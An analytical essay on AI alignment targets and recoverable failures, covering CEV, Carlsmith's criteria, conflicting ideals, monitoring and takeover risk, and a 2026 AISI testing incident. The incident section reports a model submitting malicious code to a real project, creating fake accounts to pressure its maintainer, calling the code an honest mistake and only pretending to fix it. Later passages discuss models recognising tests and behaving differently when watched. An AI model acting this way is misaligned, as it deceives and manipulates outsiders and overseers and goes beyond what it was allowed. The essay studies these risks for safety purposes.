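Alignment researchers have proposed targets that range from a complete ideal to an intermediate stage on the way to one. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act where those desires agree.

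CEV partly avoids Gaus's dilemma. Its designers do not have to know where the highest mountain is, only how to tell a machine to look for it. They also would not have to revise the definition whenever people's views of a good future changed, because it refers to what people would want, not to a particular outcome. But the machine might not find enough agreement, since the three children in Sen's example could learn more, think longer and still disagree about who should get the flute. Checking the machine's answer would also be extremely difficult, because the idealized people whose wishes define it do not exist.

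Yudkowsky later wrote that he did not intend CEV for the first powerful AI anyone builds. In 2022 he contrasted two approaches. The first is to build an AI that wants exactly what people's extrapolated wishes require and accepts no human attempt to stop it. The second is to build a corrigible AI, which does not want exactly that but lets people correct it. He considered both unsolvable, for different reasons. With the first approach, nobody could repair a small mistake in the AI's values, and some slightly wrong values might be worse than values unrelated to ours.

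Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who helped write Claude's constitution, thinks this picture sets the standard too high. On his definition, people have solved the alignment problem if they have

1. avoided a bad takeover by AI systems,
2. built superintelligent AI agents of the dangerous kind,
3. gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and
4. become able to get a significant part of those benefits from some of those agents.

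Agents can meet this standard without sharing human values if they do useful work and do not take over, even if the reason is that people can control them. The methods also do not have to work for the most intelligent AI that physics allows, since the first superintelligent systems might help people align their successors. If people never build such agents, Carlsmith says that they have avoided the problem rather than solved it, but he does not consider that route worse. Large numbers of fast AI systems only somewhat smarter than people might provide many of the same benefits more safely, though people would have to stop anyone from building the more dangerous agents or be ready for them.

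Carlsmith's standard is much easier to use than CEV because people could tell, at least roughly, whether they had met it. But meeting it would solve one problem without guaranteeing a good society. A government might meet all four conditions and still use its obedient AI systems to oppress everyone else. Carlsmith acknowledges that many other issues would remain.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes an intermediate goal called *viatopia*, a state of society from which people can go on to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. This is close to Barrett's idea of making a society better at improving itself. It also explains what is wrong with the stuck company's first move. Network access alone is worth only 3, but the company could improve from there, which it cannot do from 4.

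However, the company can see this only because the table includes the later rows. People who cannot see that far have to rely on rough signs that good futures are still possible. One such sign is that no small group holds all the power, and another is that later generations can reverse what this one decides. Even these signs are ambiguous, because people who can still reach very good futures can usually reach very bad ones too.

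### Ideals that conflict

People who agree that a target is needed may still disagree about what it is. Jha and colleagues identify three alignment ideals (Task Reliability, Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance), argue that they sometimes conflict, and trace the conflicts to two sources.

First, the ideals respond to different dangers. People who fear an AI takeover worry about systems that are too competent, while many of AI's social harms come from incompetence, as when a police force relies on a system that has learned biased associations. Making systems more competent may therefore reduce those harms but increase the risk of a takeover.

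The other source is the difference between getting what developers want and avoiding what they do not want. Developers can check fairly easily whether a model does a given task well, but they cannot list everything it should not do. Jha and colleagues give OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as an example of models improving on the first and getting worse on the second. Training can raise a model's mathematics scores, but these two models made up facts more often than the earlier GPT-4.5.

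They compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at once. This comparison is too strong for some of their examples. A single system could be accurate, socially beneficial and no threat to human control. The objection to reducing made-up facts would mostly disappear if safeguards were added at the same time, so that dispute is about the order of the steps, a case of Barrett's transitional complexity. Other conflicts are about the end state itself. If a company wants its recommender system to maximize clicks and the system does so by addicting users, it meets the standard of Task Reliability but not that of Social Judiciousness, whatever order the company takes the steps in.

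Jha and colleagues also consider the objection that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. They agree that some measures, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve all three ideals or have few drawbacks. But they reply that nobody has shown that the ideals are generally compatible, and they suggest measuring this, for instance by testing whether training a model to make up fewer facts also makes it better at scheming. Until someone has done so, a developer that fixes failures one at a time has reason to check each fix against the other ideals.

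### Failures that nobody gets to correct

Fixing failures as they appear works only if people notice the failures and survive them. Soares and Yudkowsky object mainly that neither condition will hold for very powerful AI systems. A capable system with the wrong goals has a reason to behave well until it can no longer be stopped, and by then it is too late to learn from the mistake. In their book, they compare the problem to building a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground but cannot reach the probe for repairs after launch.

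The risk depends heavily on the two conditions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each new model has a 30% chance of a serious fault, tests catch 90% of such faults, and people can recover from 95% of the rest. The chance of an irreversible disaster is then 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.15% per model, and about 3% over 20 models. If tests catch only half the faults and people can recover from only half of the rest, the chance is 7.5% per model and 79% over 20 models. Greater capability could lower both rates, since a more capable model may be better at recognizing tests and able to do more damage.

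Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues for learning from present systems in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*. He expects future AI to be largely a scaled-up version of current models, so what developers learn now should remain relevant. He also doubts that safety methods that show no sign of working on current models will work later. He does not expect a single moment when AI matches general human ability, or a single insight that makes it safe. He recommends using several imperfect layers of defence and devoting a fixed, sufficiently high share of computing power to safety at every stage.

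Barak also puts detection ahead of prevention, on the principle that an alarm protects a house better than a lock does. Someone seeking dangerous help from a model that sometimes refuses needs to succeed only once, but must avoid detection every time. If a monitor has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, it will detect at least one of 100 independent attempts more than 99% of the time. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that needs many steps to do harm, but not to one that can do irreversible harm in a single step or has learned which steps the monitor misses.

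Barak's own comparison with aviation shows the limits of learning by trial and error. About one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but it took 50 years to cut the rate of deaths per kilometre roughly a hundredfold, and Barak grants that AI developers do not have that long. Aviation engineers also survived to study each crash, whereas people might not survive a severe enough AI failure.

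Gradual progress does not by itself answer Soares and Yudkowsky, because however small the steps, some system will be the first that could do irreversible harm. Small steps make that system more like the one before it, which people could test safely. But Soares and Yudkowsky think the remaining difference is the one that matters, because nobody can safely give a model a real chance to seize control to see what it does.

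People have some influence over whether any system gets that chance. Carlsmith thinks they should try never to reach a point where one AI could easily take over. Barak argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, noting that people have so far lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea. Whether people can recover from a failure therefore depends partly on what they let AI systems control and what other defences they have built.

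Even if Soares and Yudkowsky are right, their objection does not support aiming at a perfect end state, because a developer who tried to build an AI that carries out CEV and accepts no correction would have only one attempt. Soares and Yudkowsky want governments to stop superintelligence development, which would leave more time for any approach.

### What developers could see in 2026

An incident from July 2026 tests whether failures are visible. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), was measuring how well models could break into simulated networks. The models had internet access, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5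 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that when an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. It stopped only when it reached the run's length limit.

The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in such tests. So far, people have learned the way Barak would want them to, from a failure that came to light, did little damage and led to better precautions.

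The model's reasons for doing it were harder to establish. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that nothing is real.

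Newer Claude models attacked much less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may explain the improvement. As XenoSpectrum reports, AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized they were being tested.

A lower attack rate in testing does not by itself show that a model is safer in real use. Suppose an old model attacks in 40% of test runs and a new one in 10%. Training may have made the new model less aggressive in every situation. Or the new model may recognize the test in 75% of runs and never attack in those, but still attack in 40% of the rest, which also gives 10% overall. In the first case, the new model would attack a quarter as often as the old one in real use, but in the second it might be no safer.

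Testers could compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Training models not to mention tests could make this problem worse, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning suggests. Models also do not always act more cautiously when they believe they are being tested. Mythos 5 seems to have treated the idea that its targets were simulated as permission to attack them.

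Another review, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), is relevant to whether failures would be recoverable. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low" and that Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which is related to the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic eventually found that failure, but it went unnoticed for most of a year even though no model was trying to hide it.

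Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its new models, partly because of its experience with earlier ones. This argument relies on Barak's assumption that lessons carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that capabilities and dispositions might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognize tests more often than it believes. These are milder versions of Soares and Yudkowsky's worries.

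The nonprofit evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change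 their conclusions.

Their finding supports Barak about the present, since people have time to learn from failures while models cannot yet do catastrophic harm. It does not show that anyone has learned enough to stay safe once models can do such harm, and the models' current limits may not last. In November, METR drew on much more internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The more of that research AI systems do, the sooner developers are likely to have models whose failures they might not survive.
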